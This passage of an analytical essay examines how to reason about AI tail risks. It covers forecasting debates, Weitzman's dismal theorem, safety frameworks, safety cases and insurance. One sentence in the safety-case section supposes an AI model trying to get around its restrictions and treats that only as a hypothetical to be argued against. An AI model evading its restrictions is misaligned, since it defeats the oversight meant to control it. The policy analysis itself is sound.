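Tetlock and colleagues reply that their tournaments were never meant to measure tail risks. The US intelligence community sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions with probabilities between about 10% and 90%, and the methods worked on these questions. Tetlock's group scored 25% to 70% better than the comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer.

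They see better judgement as a way to reduce false alarms. In their illustration, a warning system that catches 84% of real threats also flags 67% of harmless cases if ordinary forecasters run it, but 50% if superforecasters do. Policymakers still have to decide how many false alarms they will accept.

Their main counterargument is that society should act early against some dangers without waiting for a reliable forecast. Taleb and colleagues argue this only for heavy-tailed risks that can spread and threaten a whole system. But people can describe a scenario of that kind for genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Someone has to decide when a scenario is too implausible to act on, which requires at least an implicit judgement of probability.

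In their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask for proof that better probability estimates help anyone. They doubt, for example, that changing the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision. But Tetlock and colleagues have a more persuasive example, in which a president in late 2019 raises the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

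The mathematics supports Taleb's side on the main point, since one probability can't determine an expected loss. But a formula in the rejoinder also shows how yes-or-no forecasts can help. Write K for the threshold and P(x) for the probability of a loss above x:

expected loss from events above K = K × P(K) + the area under the curve of P(x) beyond K

The right side of the equation uses only exceedance probabilities, so good forecasts at $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion would help estimate the expected loss. But forecasts at the highest thresholds matter most and are the hardest to check. In the heavy-tailed example, damage beyond the first $100 billion of an event makes up 57% of the expected loss. Taleb recommends extreme value theory for this part of the curve, but the method needs data on many comparable events, which don't exist for AI.

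Human extinction would involve a fixed number of deaths, so the main problem is that estimates of its probability are unreliable. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, forecasters may be able to estimate the chance that losses pass a modest threshold but still have little idea how far losses could exceed it.

### When expected loss has no limit

In the heavy-tailed example, the average loss would be infinite if the exponent were 1 or lower. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) reached a similar result for society as a whole and called it the dismal theorem.

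The theorem combines two ideas. The first is that losses hurt more as people get poorer. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, each further tenfold fall in consumption does about ten times as much harm as the one before. The second is that we have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a normal distribution, allowing for every spread that fits the data produces a heavy-tailed Student t distribution.

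Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is a fifth as likely as the one before but ten times as harmful. Each fall then adds twice as much expected harm as the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each fall were instead a twentieth as likely as the one before, it would add half as much expected harm, and the total would be finite. In Weitzman's model, harm eventually grows faster than probability falls, however much data we collect. More precisely, the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption has no limit in the model, and neither does the amount society should pay now to secure that unit.

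Weitzman keeps the amount he recommends paying finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society values its own survival. But the amount then depends on that minimum, much as the expected cost of nuclear accidents depends on the assumed worst case.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) objects that the theorem requires both a very heavy tail and harm that grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second assumption implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small its chance of hitting the Earth. Real societies tolerate a tiny risk of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus also found that the tail of past collapses in consumption wasn't heavy enough for the theorem to apply.

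Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He cares more about the basic idea than its mathematical form, and he points out that Nordhaus's own climate models use the same kind of function for the value of consumption. If the function gives absurd results at the extremes, those models are fragile too.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies, which is a more serious problem for using it to guide action. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, they shouldn't affect the choice between policies. If every available policy leaves some chance of unlimited loss, all of them have an infinite expected loss, so we can't rank them. AI policy faces this problem, because neither restricting AI nor developing it quickly would eliminate every path to catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn against reasoning like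 Pascal's wager, in which an outcome is so bad that even a tiny probability of it justifies any sacrifice.

The theorem is still a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the extremes without explaining why. Nordhaus suggests a practical check, using the example of how far from a fault line to allow building. Planners could start with the earthquake expected once in 100 years, then repeat the analysis for rarer ones. If the required distance stays near 100 metres, the rarer earthquakes hardly affect the decision. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the result depends on where the planners stop.

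### Deciding without an estimate of the tail

Decision-makers often use rules that don't mention probabilities. These rules avoid some probability judgements but hide others.

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds. If tests show that a model could, for example, substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many people want such a weapon or how many would die. But setting the threshold still means judging that models below it are safe enough. The test also has to measure something closely tied to danger. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on a troubleshooting test, yet few novices succeeded in the later laboratory trial of AI help. Trend forecasts help predict when a model will reach a threshold, but not how likely harm then becomes.

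A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. An AI developer could argue that a model lacks the skills to get around its restrictions, without estimating how often it would try. But "acceptably safe" implies a probability, and so does confidence that the argument has no gaps. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. A review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that people had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades, and that this assumption had undermined its safety case.

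Regulators can also use stress scenarios, as bank supervisors do when they ask whether a bank would survive a hypothetical recession. For example, they might require each bank to show that it could operate for a week after the failure of an AI model that many banks use. The regulator doesn't have to estimate how often such a failure would happen, but choosing a week over two months means judging that the longer failure is too unlikely or too expensive to prepare for. Nordhaus's check would help with that choice, because the regulator could lengthen the failure in the scenario and see whether the required preparations keep growing.

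For systemic risks, Taleb and colleagues take a precautionary approach that requires evidence of no harm rather than evidence of harm. They compare this to getting off a plane if you doubt the pilot's skill. The passenger doesn't need to know the chance of a crash, but assumes that staying on the ground is safer. That assumption is disputable for AI, since a halt in one country might leave development to less careful companies elsewhere.

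Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk from AI were negligible. This avoids choosing a probability, but a government that adopts only such policies is acting as if the risk were low. If the risk is high, those policies may be far too weak.

Another approach is to limit the damage from failures, whatever their cause. Cooke, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that disaster researchers study who is exposed to a hazard and how vulnerable they are, as well as the hazard itself. He also summarises the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that major accidents are inevitable in complex systems where failures spread quickly. Perrow recommends adding buffers and delays, among other changes. For example, a bank could delay large payments by its AI agents, which would help against both a hijacked agent and a faulty update. The bank doesn't need to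 know which is more likely, but it still has to decide how much delay the protection justifies. It also assumes that the safeguard won't make matters worse, although safeguards can add complexity and make staff complacent.

Decision-makers can bring much of this hidden judgement into the open by calculating the probability at which a measure becomes worthwhile:

break-even probability = cost of the measure / (loss × share of the risk it removes)

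If a measure costs $2 billion and removes a fifth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the break-even probability is 1%. The decision-maker then only has to judge whether the probability of the disaster is above or below 1%.

Comparing forecasts with a measure's break-even probability also shows when a disagreement between forecasters matters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and AI experts gave 0.35%. A measure with a break-even probability of 0.001% would be worthwhile on either estimate, while a measure that breaks even at 1% would not be worthwhile on either. If the break-even probability is 0.1%, the decision depends on which group is right. The method still requires estimates of the loss and of the measure's effect, and for a heavy-tailed risk the loss may be as hard to estimate as the probability.

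### What insurers do

Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so their behaviour is some evidence of which AI risks they think they can price. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, describes a large gap between the cover available and the possible losses. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, though these insurers have a financial interest in selling cover.

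A low limit on payouts lets an insurer avoid estimating the tail, because the customer bears any loss above the limit. Suppose losses above $10 million follow a power law. If the exponent is 1.1, the average such loss is $110 million, but with a $50 million limit the average payout is only about $25 million. If the exponent is 0.7, the average loss is infinite, but the average payout is only about $31 million. The insurer mainly needs to know how often claims will occur, which it can estimate partly from simulated tests of the AI model.

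Limits on individual policies don't protect insurers from correlated losses. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion a year. If all the customers rely on one AI model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $100 billion and otherwise pays nothing. The expected cost is $1 billion a year in both cases, and every claim is well below the $50 million limit. To price the second case, the insurer would need the probability of a shared failure, which it can't estimate from individual customers' claims.

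Insurers can avoid the judgement by refusing cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. AIG and Chubb are among the insurers that could use the generative AI exclusions. The broker Marsh called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. An insurer may exclude a risk because it can't estimate it rather than because it thinks the risk is high.

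Most insured AI risk currently falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. The Journal gives an estimate that these "silent" policies account for more than 90% of the total, and attributes it to the broker Aon. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the same figure to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and says that these risks are largely unpriced. Charging nothing extra for AI is correct only if AI adds no risk, and few insurers would say they believe that.

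Some industry officials want the US government to provide a backstop. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage and trillions in wider economic losses. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Terrorism insurance offers a precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers excluded terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to cover most of the insured losses from very large attacks.

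A backstop would let insurers cover ordinary AI losses without estimating the extreme ones, but taxpayers would take on a risk that the insurers couldn't price. The terrorism programme doesn't charge insurers a premium in advance. If an AI backstop worked the same way, developers wouldn't pay for the most extreme risks they create and would have less reason to reduce them.
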